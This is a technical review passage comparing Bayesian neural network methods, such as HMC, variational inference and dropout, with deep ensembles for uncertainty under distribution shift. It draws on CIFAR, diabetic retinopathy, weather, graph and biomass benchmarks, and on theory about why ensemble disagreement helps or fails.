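The network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was again a 20-layer ResNet. It used filter response normalisation, because batch normalisation makes the likelihood of one training image depend on the others in its batch. All methods used the same 40,960 training images without augmentation. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, including average accuracy over 16 corruptions at five strengths. Agreement is the share of clean test images for which a method predicts the same class as HMC.

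| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement with HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | **89.64%** | 70.91% | 94.01% between chains |
| Single network | 83.44% | 71.04% | 85.48% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 76.99% | 91.52% |
| Variational inference | 86.45% | 75.40% | 88.75% |
| SGLD | 89.32% | **78.80%** | 91.54% |
| Cyclical sampler with momentum | 89.63% | 76.43% | **92.67%** |

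HMC was 1.15 percentage points more accurate than the ensemble on clean images. It also had the best NLL on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the film reviews. This is strong evidence that Bayesian averaging can suit neural networks. At least on unshifted data, poor approximations were part of the reason earlier Bayesian methods had performed badly.

Despite this advantage, HMC was less well calibrated on CIFAR-10 than the deep ensemble and variational inference, and its confidence was lower than its accuracy. The published NLLs use the raw probabilities, so fitting a temperature for each method might change the size of HMC's lead.

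The lack of augmentation limits the practical meaning of these scores more seriously. Wenzel and colleagues trained a single 20-layer ResNet with ordinary flips and crops and reached 92.22% on CIFAR-10. The comparison is loose because that network also used all 50,000 training images and batch normalisation, but a conventional network still beat the most exact Bayesian average available. The HMC result shows which method wins under restrictions that allow a clean Bayesian analysis but that most developers have no reason to accept.

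On five small regression datasets of the kind used in the original ensemble paper, HMC also matched or beat nearly all the other methods tested in both error and NLL, but those methods did not include a deep ensemble. HMC was slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar inputs. It ranked a random CIFAR-100 image as less certain than a random CIFAR-10 image in 85.7% of cases, compared with 85.3% for the ensemble. When images of house numbers replaced the CIFAR-100 images, HMC scored 88.1% and the ensemble 85.3%, both far below the 99.1% of a specialised detector.

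No test can prove that a sampler has found every important region of the posterior, so Izmailov and colleagues compared chains started from different weights. For 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, the variation across chains was close to the variation within a single chain. Some individual weights varied much more across chains, so the chains had not covered the same region of weight space. But they made largely the same predictions, which matters more for the comparison with ensembles.

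Single networks drawn by HMC were often overconfident. For some images, one sampled network gave the true label a probability near 1 and another gave it a probability near 0, while their average was reasonable. The choice of prior mattered surprisingly little on familiar data, and three differently shaped priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on film reviews. The prior that Wenzel and colleagues suspected was bad did little harm there, but it mattered a great deal once the inputs changed.

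### One dead pixel

HMC's accuracy fell to 70.91% on corrupted images, where Bayesian averaging is supposed to help. That was six points below the ensemble and no better than a single network. HMC did worst with noise and blur. At the highest strength of a corruption that makes images blocky, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary network.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found a simple cause. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the correct label for each input the same. In MNIST, the pixels in the corners of the image are black, with a value of zero, in every training example. Consider one such pixel, x_k, and a unit in the first layer that computes

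output = max(0, b + Σ_i w_i x_i)

Since x_k is always zero, the weight w_k never affects a prediction on the training data. The likelihood p(D | w) is the same for every value of w_k. If the prior treats w_k as independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule leaves it unchanged:

p(w_k | D) = p(w_k)

Training on 60,000 digits provides no information about this weight beyond the prior, so each network sampled from the posterior has a random value there. This value is harmless on clean test images because it is still multiplied by zero, but it enters the calculation if noise turns the pixel on.

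The errors don't cancel, even though the random weights average to zero, because the unit discards negative values. In a linear model they would cancel. Suppose the rest of the unit's input adds up to −1, so that its output should be 0, and the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If the dead pixel changes from 0 to 1, some sampled networks give a positive output and the rest still give 0, so the average output rises from 0 to 0.08. If a hundred dead pixels change in the same way, the average rises to about 3.5. Similar errors occur in every unit of the first layer.

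Ordinary training avoids this because weight decay pushes a useless weight towards zero, where the Gaussian prior peaks. The MAP solution therefore ignores the pixel whatever its value. Each member of a deep ensemble is roughly a MAP solution, so the ensemble ignores it too. Izmailov and colleagues note that without weight decay, such weights would stay at their random starting values. An ensemble trained without it could therefore have a milder form of the same fault.

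Dead pixels are the simplest case of a general problem. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness in training. Only the sum of their two weights then affects the predictions, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. More generally, if all training inputs satisfy some linear equation

c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + c_m x_m = c₀

then one combination of the first-layer weights learns nothing from the data. An input that breaks the equation exposes that combination. Natural images are full of near-equalities between neighbouring pixels, and random noise breaks them all at once. Rotating or shifting a digit mostly preserves them, which fits the finding that HMC coped fairly well with those changes. The same reasoning covers convolutional networks, which apply one small filter all over an image. There the equation has to hold within every small patch of the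 training images.

A direct test supported the explanation. Izmailov and colleagues added noise to MNIST images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This noise hardly affected the ordinary network but made the Bayesian average perform much worse. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation, the two were about equally robust.

With a convolutional network and one common prior, the Bayesian average did no better than random guessing on digits with added fog or changed brightness, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. When networks trained on handwritten digits were tested on house numbers, the Bayesian versions were almost 20 points worse than the ensemble. A cold posterior with τ = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise, hurt in other cases and made little difference on average.

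Since the fault lies in weights that keep their prior, Izmailov and colleagues changed the prior. Their version for the first layer is a bell curve with covariance

αΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small number. A direction in which the inputs never vary gets a variance of only ε, so the weights stay close to zero there. This made the Bayesian average competitive with deep ensembles in two of the experiments, especially under noise. It was not a complete repair. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the average was still worse than a single ordinary network, and a convolutional network on MNIST needed a further change to its prior.

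This explanation doesn't account for SGLD, which also targets the posterior but had the best accuracy on corrupted images in the earlier table. SGLD may have stayed too close to an ordinary trained solution for its unconstrained weights to spread out fully. Izmailov and colleagues similarly suggest in their HMC study that when an approximate Bayesian method does well on corrupted data, it may be approximating the posterior poorly. If so, variational inference and dropout were robust in the 2019 benchmark partly because they were inexact.

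### Whether an ensemble is a Bayesian method

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian inference, but Wilson and Izmailov argue that they are a good way of doing Bayesian inference. On this view, users need the average prediction over the posterior, so any approximation should aim to get that average right. Ordinary training replaces the posterior with a single set of weights. A deep ensemble uses several, which helps most if they make different predictions. A second network that behaves just like the first adds nothing to the estimate, even if it is a valid sample from the posterior. An accurate average therefore does not require samples from the posterior, or even a faithful approximation to it.

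The argument depends on ensemble members really being different, which Fort and colleagues measured. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and compared independent training runs with four ways of generating variants of one trained network. These were dropout, steps in random directions, and samples from two kinds of bell curve fitted to the last stage of training. Distance between weights is a poor measure of difference, because reordering a network's units changes its weights without changing any prediction. Fort and colleagues therefore counted disagreements:

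diversity = share of test images with different predicted classes / (1 − accuracy)

Dividing disagreement by the error rate corrects for inaccurate networks disagreeing more easily. If a network with 90% accuracy disagrees with the original on 5% of the images, its diversity is 0.5. Independent runs gave a better combination of accuracy and diversity than any of the four local methods. The gap grew with harder tasks and more powerful networks.

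These results explain why an ensemble can beat dropout or a single Gaussian, but they do not compare ensembles with Bayesian inference in general, because the main experiments included no sampler like HMC. Izmailov and colleagues later found that one HMC chain produced widely differing predictions and moved between regions that look like separate solutions in a two-dimensional slice of the landscape. With the same total computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one. Getting trapped near one solution is thus a weakness of particular approximations, which independent restarts can partly fix. Wilson and Izmailov propose MultiSWAG, which fits a Gaussian around each of several independently trained networks. They report that it improves considerably on both a single network and a single Gaussian, with a training time similar to that of a deep ensemble.

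The objection is that independent training does not sample from any posterior. Suppose 90% of the posterior probability lies around solution A and 10% around solution B, but training reaches each from half of all random starts. A large ensemble will count them equally, and adding members will never correct this. Each member also leaves out the range of good network weights around its solution. Gillis and Trappenberg, who rate deep ensembles highly, still put them in a different category from methods that sample a posterior.

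HMC can be used to test how much this matters. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble chose the same class as HMC 91.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for variational inference, which is Bayesian by design. But the ensemble's probabilities were slightly further from HMC's than SGLD's were, although the text of the HMC study contradicts its table on this point. On corrupted images, the ensemble agreed with HMC only 79.3% of the time and was much more accurate than HMC. Izmailov and colleagues take the success of ensembles as a reason to bring approximate inference closer to the Bayesian ideal. Their conclusion holds for the clean images, but a method that imitated HMC more closely would have reproduced its errors on the corrupted ones.

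Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggested another reading in 2025, based on empirical Bayes, in which the data determine the prior. The usual way to do this is to choose the prior π(w) that makes the observed data most probable:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) π(w) dw

The right-hand side is an average of p(D | w), so it cannot exceed the largest value of p(D | w). The best possible prior therefore puts all its weight on the settings that fit the data best. Suppose training finds five equally good settings and the prior gives each a probability of 1/5. All five have the same likelihood, so the posterior also gives each a probability of 1/5. The Bayesian average is then the average of the five networks, so a deep ensemble is exact Bayesian inference under this prior.

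The derivation is sound, but the criterion gives no reason to prefer an ensemble to a single network, because a prior that puts all its mass on one of the five networks makes the data equally probable. The prior also uses the training labels, which then count a second time in the likelihood. This objection applies less to the repaired prior for dead pixels because that prior depends only on the inputs.

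Computing time may soon matter less in choosing between the two approaches. If Sommer and Rügamer are right that sampling from a good starting point now takes about as long as the training before it, a developer could draw many networks with less computation than a five-member ensemble requires. Faster sampling alone would not solve the problem of the dead pixel, however. That would still take a better prior, because a weight that the data never constrain keeps its prior distribution in the exact posterior.

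## Retinal screening and other tests on applied data

Most comparisons so far used benchmark photographs, often with artificial corruptions. Applied data are a harder test because the shifts are real and someone has to decide which predictions to act on. The best-studied case is diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Specialists grade photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most advanced), and guidelines recommend referring patients with grade 2 or above to an ophthalmologist.

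### Referring the least certain cases

In the benchmark task, a network predicts whether an eye has reached grade 2. It refers a fixed share of eyes, those with the least certain predictions, to a specialist, and researchers score its predictions on the rest. If uncertain predictions are more often wrong, accuracy on the remaining eyes rises as the network refers more. Referring eyes at random would not change accuracy.

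Temperature scaling can't improve this score. Suppose a network gives three eyes disease probabilities of 55%, 10% and 98%. Their log-odds are 0.2, −2.2 and 3.9, and the network refers the first eye because its log-odds are closest to zero. Dividing all three by the same temperature leaves the first eye's log-odds closest to zero, so the network still refers that eye. The temperature affects referrals only if the clinic sets a confidence threshold, such as 95%, instead of referring a fixed share of eyes. An ensemble can change which eyes are referred, because its members' predictions may differ for one eye and match for another.

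In *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks*, Filos, Farquhar and colleagues (2019) trained small convolutional networks on about 28,000 photographs from the United States. They tested the networks on 53,576 more photographs from the same source and on photographs from India, taken with different equipment and from a different population. The table gives accuracy in percent.

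| Method | US, none referred | US, half referred | India, none referred | India, half referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 84.2 | 86.1 | 76.5 | 77.5 |
| Variational inference | 84.3 | 88.1 | 77.2 | 81.1 |
| MC dropout | 84.5 | 91.3 | 78.6 | 84.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.6 | 89.9 | 78.8 | 84.3 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | **85.3** | **92.4** | **79.4** | **87.1** |

Without referral, the methods were about equally accurate on the US images. They did only a little better than calling every eye healthy, which would be right 80.8% of the time. They differed in how well they identified cases to refer. On the Indian images, referring half the eyes raised accuracy by one percentage point for the single network and by 5.5 points for both dropout and the deep ensemble. The single network was the dropout network with dropout turned off, so dropout's advantage came from averaging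 rather than better training.

Filos and colleagues argue that these results overturn the rankings from small regression datasets. They cite an earlier comparison in which variational inference had a better average rank than dropout, the reverse of the order here. But in their own table of regression results, variational inference has the worst log-likelihood on seven of nine datasets, which agrees with the retinal test. The order of ensembles and dropout carried over less well, since ensembles had beaten the original dropout results on most of the regression datasets but dropout was slightly ahead on the US photographs.

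### A larger retinal benchmark

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, extended this work with a ResNet-50, which has about ten times as many parameters. They tested an ordinary network, MC dropout and four kinds of variational inference, each alone and as an ensemble of three. This avoids the common mistake of comparing an ensemble of ordinary networks with a single Bayesian one. They tried at least 32 settings for each method and trained the best one six times. (Yarin Gal, who co-invented MC dropout, is an author of both retinal benchmarks.)

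On US photographs, a single dropout network was right 90.9% of the time without referral and 97.4% with half the eyes referred. The deep ensemble reached 90.3% and 97.2%, despite taking three training runs. Part of dropout's advantage may come from its effect on training, because this time the ordinary networks were trained without it. An ensemble of three dropout networks did best, at 91.6% and 97.8%.

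The methods ranked differently on 2,929 Indian photographs. The table includes the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random diseased eye gets a higher disease probability than a random healthy one. "Mean-field" is variational inference with independent weights, and "rank-1" is a version that needs fewer computing resources because it randomises only a few multipliers per layer. All figures are percentages.

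| Method | Accuracy, none referred | Accuracy, half referred | Accuracy, 70% referred | AUC, none referred | AUC, 70% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 86.2 | 87.6 | 85.4 | 92.2 | 55.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 87.5 | 92.4 | 90.1 | **94.2** | 67.4 |
| MC dropout | 86.8 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 94.0 | 65.3 |
| Dropout ensemble | 87.6 | 88.0 | 87.7 | 94.1 | 62.3 |
| Mean-field | 84.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 91.4 | 93.0 |
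| Mean-field ensemble | 87.0 | **93.7** | **94.0** | 93.2 | **94.2** |
| Rank-1 | 86.2 | 91.4 | 89.5 | 92.5 | 75.1 |
| Rank-1 ensemble | **88.3** | 93.5 | 93.8 | 94.1 | 92.4 |

The deep ensemble's most confident predictions were less reliable than its moderately confident ones. Its error rate was 9.9% on the 30% of eyes it was most certain about and 7.6% on the most certain half, which implies an error rate of about 4% on the 20% in between. Its AUC fell from 94.2% to 67.4%, although the lower figure varied a lot between runs. Band and colleagues conclude that referral based on most methods' uncertainty was no better than random referral under this shift. That is too harsh on the deep ensemble, since referral did raise its accuracy, but a clinic could not safely leave its most confident diagnoses unchecked.

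AUC, the usual measure of diagnostic quality, would not have revealed the problem. Without referral, it was higher on the Indian images than on the US ones, and nearly all the methods met the British National Health Service's minimum standard for automated screening. The networks also did not become less certain on the unfamiliar images. The deep ensemble was more uncertain about a random Indian photograph than about a random US one in only 41.7% of cases, and even for the mean-field ensemble the figure was only 52.4%.

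Calibration was poor on familiar images too. On the US test set, the single network had an NLL of 1.27 and the deep ensemble 0.60. Always predicting 19%, the share of diseased eyes, would give a better NLL, about 0.49. This may be partly because the training loss gave extra weight to the rarer diseased eyes, which distorts the probabilities, and because Band and colleagues selected settings by AUC, which ignores calibration. Neither retinal benchmark used temperature scaling. A very high temperature turns every prediction into 50%, which gives an NLL of 0.69, so the best temperature would have cut the single network's NLL to 0.69 or less.

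### More severe disease, and ensembles of Bayesian networks

In another test, the networks were trained on grades 0 to 2 only, then shown 3,524 eyes with grades 3 and 4. All these eyes are diseased, so accuracy is the share of severe cases the network detects. Single networks detected 74.4% and deep ensembles 74.5%. With half the eyes referred, the figures were 93.2% and 89.8%, a difference within the margin of error. The ensemble reduced the ECE from 0.23 to 0.15, so it was better calibrated but no better at choosing which eyes to refer. A single dropout network detected 86.4%, or 99.5% with half the eyes referred.

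Ensembling often improved Bayesian methods, but less consistently than the first benchmark suggested. Filos and colleagues had found that an ensemble of dropout networks clearly beat a single network on Indian images. In the larger benchmark it did not, with accuracies of 88.0% and 88.1% when half the eyes were referred. The mean-field and rank-1 methods gained more, presumably because separate training runs reach different regions of weight space. On severe disease, ensembling raised the detection rate of all five Bayesian methods by 0.7 to 2.4 points, but with half the eyes referred it slightly lowered the rate for four of them.

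Labelled images from the new source may help more than changing the method. Band and colleagues repeated the tuning with 733 Indian photographs added to the validation data. Although they used these photographs only to choose settings, not for training, accuracy on the Indian test set improved and referral became more effective.

### Street scenes and weather

Ensembles outperformed dropout more clearly on street scenes. In *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* (2019), Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön compared the two on labelling every pixel of a scene and on estimating distances. They trained models on computer-generated scenes, tested them on real ones, and found that ensembles gave more reliable uncertainty estimates.

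In *Shifts*, Malinin, Band and colleagues collected data with natural shifts from weather forecasting, translation and self-driving cars. Their baselines were all ensembles, so the results show how an ensemble compares with one model but not with Bayesian methods. The weather models were boosted decision trees instead of neural networks. Their training data came from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April, and the shifted test data came from snowy and polar climates between May and July.

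An ensemble of ten reduced the typical temperature error from 1.60 to 1.52 degrees Celsius in familiar climates and from 2.60 to 2.37 degrees in new ones. Malinin and colleagues also replaced a growing share of the forecasts with the true values, starting with the least certain, and averaged the remaining squared error over all shares. The ensemble reduced this average by 42%, a much larger benefit than without replacement. For predicting the type of precipitation, a similar score improved by only 9%.

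Disagreement among the ensemble members was better at detecting an unfamiliar climate than the total variance, which also includes the noise each model predicts. Disagreement ranked a random record from an unfamiliar climate above a random familiar one in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for the total variance. But the total variance was better at identifying poor temperature forecasts. Some familiar weather is hard to predict, and unfamiliar inputs are not always difficult.

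### Graph networks whose members agree

Some data come as graphs, in which links connect items such as stretches of road or atoms in a molecule. A graph neural network updates its description of each item, or node, by combining it with its neighbours' descriptions, a step called message passing. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, tested ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets.

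They measured the gain as exp(NLL of one network − NLL of the ensemble), the factor by which the ensemble raises the probability of a typical true label. In classification, the gain was below 1%, compared with roughly 20% in their reference image studies. In regression, it was usually about 5%, compared with a reference gain that was also roughly 20%.

The contrast with images is real but somewhat overstated, because this measure depends on how much room there is for improvement. On one dataset of drug molecules, a single network already had an NLL of 0.115, so even perfect predictions would have gained only 12%. Some image tests also show gains well below 20%. In Ashukha and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ten wide ResNets gained only 3% over one. The CiteSeer citation dataset is better evidence of the contrast, because a single network's NLL of 0.929 left plenty of room for improvement and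 the ensemble's NLL was the same.

The worst failure was in filling in missing traffic speeds on a road network. A constant forecast had an NLL of 1.37, a single graph network 2.51 and the ensemble 2.39. A Bayesian graph network scored 1.32, and a Gaussian process designed for smooth signals on graphs scored 0.98.

Vieira and colleagues attribute these results to "epistemic collapse", in which the members learn almost the same function, so their disagreement adds little. When they kept the ensemble's average prediction but took the variance from one randomly chosen member, the NLL barely changed on two of three regression datasets. Most of the small gain therefore came from better point predictions. The members' weights did differ, since a network built by averaging them generally performed worse than a single member.

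The proposed cause is that message passing makes neighbouring nodes' predictions similar. Let f be a network's predictions at all the nodes. Their roughness, called the Dirichlet energy, is

E(f) = Σ (f_i − f_j)², summed over linked nodes i and j

Suppose every member fits the training labels exactly and the members' average energy is at most ρ. Then

total variance between members ≤ (ρ − E_min) / λ

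where E_min is the lowest energy any function fitting the labels could have, and λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the labelled ones.

On a road with three points, for example, the speeds at the two ends are known to be 0 and 1 in some unit, and the networks must predict the speed f in the middle. The energy is f² + (1 − f)², which has a minimum of 0.5 at f = 0.5. The middle point has two links, so λ is 2. If the networks' average energy is at most 0.52, the variance of their predictions is at most 0.02/2 = 0.01, so the standard deviation is at most 0.1. Networks that make smooth predictions can differ only slightly near labelled points, whatever their starting weights.

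Agreement among ensemble members is a problem when their predictions are wrong. To test for this, Vieira and colleagues trained on sparsely connected parts of two graphs and tested on densely connected parts. On one graph, the share of variance the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36, yet its likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3%. The members had become much less accurate without disagreeing enough to reveal it. The largest gain, about 14%, came on a dataset where linked nodes often have different values, as the theory predicts, though the gain varied widely between runs. The bound cannot explain why the Bayesian network did better on the road data, because it applies to any network with equally smooth predictions.

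### Forest maps and the missing noise

Disagreement can also be too small because it leaves out noise in the data. *Calibrated Uncertainty for Wall-to-Wall Biomass Mapping with Neural Processes* (Young and Keshav, 2026) estimated the density of forest biomass between scattered laser measurements from space. It used an attentive neural process, a network that takes nearby measurements as an additional input and predicts a mean and a variance. The table shows how many measurements from a region of the Colombian Amazon fell within one, two and three predicted standard deviations.

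| Method | Within 1 | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal level | 68.3% | 95.4% | 99.7% |
| Attentive neural process | 79.1% | 94.1% | 98.0% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 65.2% | 90.0% | 95.9% |
| MC dropout | 26.1% | 53.0% | 73.1% |
| Random forest | 19.1% | 39.8% | 59.8% |

The dropout network and the random forest measured uncertainty only by the spread of their predictions, so their intervals were far too narrow. The ensembles that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained on squared error had the same problem. The neural process had two advantages: it predicted a variance, and it was given neighbouring measurements that the other learned models did not receive. Its accuracy was about the same as theirs.

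Coverage at one level can be misleading. A random forest with 1,000 deep trees covered 74.4% of measurements within one standard deviation, which alone would suggest that its uncertainty estimates were slightly cautious. However, its errors divided by the predicted standard deviations had a spread of 1.65 instead of 1. Most of its intervals were wide enough, but a minority missed badly. The neural process had a milder form of this problem, with intervals too wide at one standard deviation and slightly too narrow at three.

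### Who gains from an ensemble

An ensemble's average gain, like an average calibration score, can hide differences between groups of people. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) compared results by age, gender and race on face photographs and chest X-rays. Ensembles improved performance overall but helped some groups more than others, which could widen existing gaps in measures such as the share of true cases detected.

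They trace the effect to differences between groups in how much the members disagree. Averaging removes few errors in a group where all the members make the same mistakes. The gap can grow without that group becoming worse off.

The proposed correction changes the decision rule and leaves the networks unchanged. It uses a 2016 method by Moritz Hardt and colleagues that sets a separate decision threshold for each group to equalise a chosen error rate. Schweighofer and colleagues found the method particularly effective for ensembles because ensembles' probabilities are better calibrated. The method requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, which may be impossible or unlawful in some settings.

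### When disagreement is useful

An ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes and disagree on the inputs they get wrong. Graph networks often fail the first condition because message passing correlates their predictions. The retinal ensemble failed the second condition on Indian photographs. Its members disagreed enough to lower the NLL from 2.68 to 1.60, a far larger gain than in any of the graph tests, but many of its most confident diagnoses were still wrong. Presumably the members had learned the same misleading cues from the same US images.

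A developer can check the first condition by training only two or three networks and comparing their predictions on unlabelled inputs from the new source. If the networks almost never disagree, adding more is unlikely to help. Checking the second condition requires some labels, and the retinal results suggest that some of these should go to cases where all the networks are confident, since a referral system would never send those cases to a specialist.

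## One larger network against an ensemble

An ensemble of four networks takes four times as much computation to train and run as one network. A developer could spend the same resources on a single larger network, which would then be the simple baseline for judging the ensemble. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, a 2022 paper by Taiga Abe and four colleagues, reports that a single network that matches an ensemble on ordinary test data does about as well on shifted data too.

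### Matching the accuracy first

Abe's group used ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, with five copies of each, and formed ensembles from four of the five. They also collected 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks from other researchers. They then closely examined two ensembles and a single wide ResNet that performed about as well. CIFAR-10.1, one of the shifted test sets in the table, is a new set of photographs collected in the same way as CIFAR-10. CINIC-10, another shifted test set, has the same classes as CIFAR-10, but its pictures come from ImageNet.

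| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Shifted test set | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ResNet-18s | 94.26% | CIFAR-10.1 | 86.10% |
| One wide ResNet-18 | 94.28% | CIFAR-10.1 | 86.26% |
| Four VGG-11s | 93.44% | CINIC-10 | 67.88% |
| One wide ResNet-18 | 94.32% | CINIC-10 | 68.84% |

In the first comparison, the ensemble and the single network also had nearly the same Brier scores, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1. The second comparison is less closely matched, since the single network leads by almost a percentage point on both test sets.

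These pairs match in accuracy but differ in size. Making a network four times as wide multiplies the weights in most layers by about 16, while an ensemble of four has only four times as many weights as one member. The ensemble may therefore take fewer resources to reach a given accuracy.

The group also measured how much each approach improved the Brier score of a single ResNet-18 on each image. The ensemble and the wide network mostly helped on the same images, and their improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. This similarity was not significantly different from that between two matched ensembles or two matched single networks.

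### Whether disagreement is a separate warning

A common explanation for why ensembles are more cautious on unfamiliar inputs is that their members disagree there. To test it, Abe's group defined the uncertainty of a prediction as 1 − Σ p_k², where p_k is the probability of class k. For an ensemble, this splits exactly into two parts:

uncertainty of the average = disagreement + average uncertainty of the members

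Disagreement here is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. Suppose two members each give one class 80% and the other 20%, so each has an uncertainty of 0.32. If both favour "cat", their average also has an uncertainty of 0.32 and the disagreement is zero. If one favours "cat" and the other "dog", their average gives each class 50%, which has an uncertainty of 0.50, and the disagreement is 0.18. The members are equally uncertain in both cases, so the difference between the cases comes only from their disagreement.

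If disagreement is a separate warning sign, it should be higher on shifted images than on familiar ones for which the members are equally uncertain. In most of the group's tests, it differed by a few percent or less. Some increases under artificial corruption were larger, for example with one network design under the strongest noise, but they were not consistent. Disagreement rose on shifted images overall, but mainly because the individual members were less certain. The group contrasts this with a Gaussian process on artificial data, whose posterior variance was much higher away from the training points even at the same noise level. They therefore advise caution in treating disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

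All the shifted images in these tests belonged to known classes. The results therefore do not contradict Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' finding that disagreement helped when networks trained on digits received letters. They also do not make disagreement useless, since it is exactly what an ensemble gains in Brier score:

Brier score of the average = average Brier score of the members − disagreement

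If the image in the example shows a cat and the members disagree, their Brier scores are 0.08 and 1.28, which average 0.68. The ensemble scores 0.50, which is lower than that average by 0.18, the amount of disagreement between the members. The improvements from ensembling and from using a larger network are correlated, which suggests that a larger network would improve on many of the same images.

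### Shifted data and the 2019 control

Networks that are more accurate on one test set are usually more accurate on a shifted version of it, and a line often fits the relation well. If an ensemble did better on the shifted data than this line predicts from its accuracy on the original set, it would be robust in a way that single networks are not.

Ensembles did no better on shifted data than their performance on the original test data predicted, whether measured by accuracy, NLL or Brier score. Abe et al. fitted separate lines to 93 single ImageNet networks and 274 ensembles, using a newly collected ImageNet test set as the shifted data. For the error rate, the coefficients were 0.105 for single networks and 0.101 for ensembles. For the Brier score, they were 0.159 and 0.156. Ensembles that mixed different designs followed the same trend, as did MC dropout.

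The evidence on calibration is weaker. A network's ECE on unshifted data barely predicts its ECE on shifted data, so the group used a root-mean-square calibration error instead. On ImageNet, the fitted line explained only about 11% of the variation in that measure, which makes it a poor standard for judging ensembles. (The fits published for CIFAR-10.1 also repeat those for CINIC-10 to the last digit, presumably by mistake, so they add no evidence.)

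This result and the apparently conflicting one from the 2019 benchmark can both be true, because the two studies held different things fixed. Ovadia and colleagues doubled a network's filters, which helped very little and did not reproduce the ensemble's advantage on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Abe's group chose networks of any size or design that already matched an ensemble on unshifted data. Doubling a network's width may not make it as good as an ensemble, but a network that is as good on unshifted data may hold up equally well under shift.

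The studies also emphasised different shifts. Ovadia and colleagues used artificial corruptions, some of them severe, while Abe's group focused on newly collected photographs. Under the heaviest corruptions, single networks themselves departed from the trend, although their results still overlapped heavily with those of ensembles. The 2022 paper is therefore good evidence that a larger network can match an ensemble's accuracy and proper scores under moderate shift. It is weaker evidence about ECE under severe corruption, where the ensemble's lead was most striking in the 2019 study.

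It can be hard to find a single network that matches an ensemble. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* still recommends ensembling as a reliable way to improve a given network, and treats the choice between a single network and an ensemble as depending mostly on the resources each requires.

### Forcing members to disagree

If disagreement is what an ensemble gains from averaging, training the members to disagree more might seem an obvious improvement. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this with 574 ensembles and four ways of changing disagreement during training. One of them trains all the members together on

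ensemble NLL + (1 + γ) × (average member NLL − ensemble NLL)

The expression in brackets is the gain from averaging, which grows as the members disagree more. With γ = 0, the loss is the average NLL of the members, as in ordinary training. A negative γ encourages disagreement and a positive one discourages it.

Encouraging disagreement improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks (LeNet and an eight-layer ResNet), but it made 61% of 134 ensembles of larger networks worse and did not significantly change another 29%. Discouraging disagreement hurt 56% of the small-network ensembles, while 74% of the large-network ensembles did as well as before or better. The results for NLL, Brier score and ECE were similar to those for accuracy.

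Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how often large networks are both confident and correct. Suppose four members each give the true class a probability of 99%, for an NLL of 0.01. They can disagree more only if at least one becomes less confident. If one falls to 60%, the average falls to 89% and the NLL rises to 0.11. In the experiments, disagreement increased mostly on images that an ordinary ensemble already got right, whereas it would help if it increased only on images that the ensemble gets wrong. Small networks make more uncertain and wrong predictions, so they have more to gain from disagreement.

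Two further results support this account. Large regression networks did benefit from encouraging disagreement, presumably because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Networks trained with label smoothing, which makes them less confident, were also harmed less by it. The ImageNet result fits the account less well. The accuracy of ensembles of three ResNet-18s fell from 71.49% in ordinary training to 70.16% at γ = −0.9, although they were wrong on more than a quarter of the images and should have had plenty of errors to fix.

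Combining different network designs adds disagreement without making the members worse. Abe and colleagues built 1,477 ensembles this way and found that they did slightly better than single-design ensembles with equally good members. But the best ensembles usually contained the best individual networks, even though those networks made nearly the same predictions. Replacing the members with better networks helped more than making them more varied.

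### The ratio of disagreement to error

Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, give a rule for when an ensemble will reduce errors. They study majority voting, in which each member votes for one class, so their results concern accuracy and not calibration. They compare two quantities:

improvement = (average member error − ensemble error) / average member error

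ratio = share of inputs on which two random members disagree / average member error

The ratio is almost the same as the diversity score that Fort and colleagues used. For K classes, Theisen and colleagues prove that

ratio ≥ improvement ≥ [2(K − 1)/K] × ratio − (3K − 4)/K

Suppose the members are wrong on 10% of inputs and two of them disagree on 5%. The ratio of disagreement to error is 0.5, so voting can remove at most half of the errors. With two classes, the lower limit on the fraction of errors removed is the ratio minus 1, so if the members disagreed on 15% of inputs, voting would remove at least half of their errors. With ten classes, the lower limit is above zero only when the ratio exceeds about 1.44.

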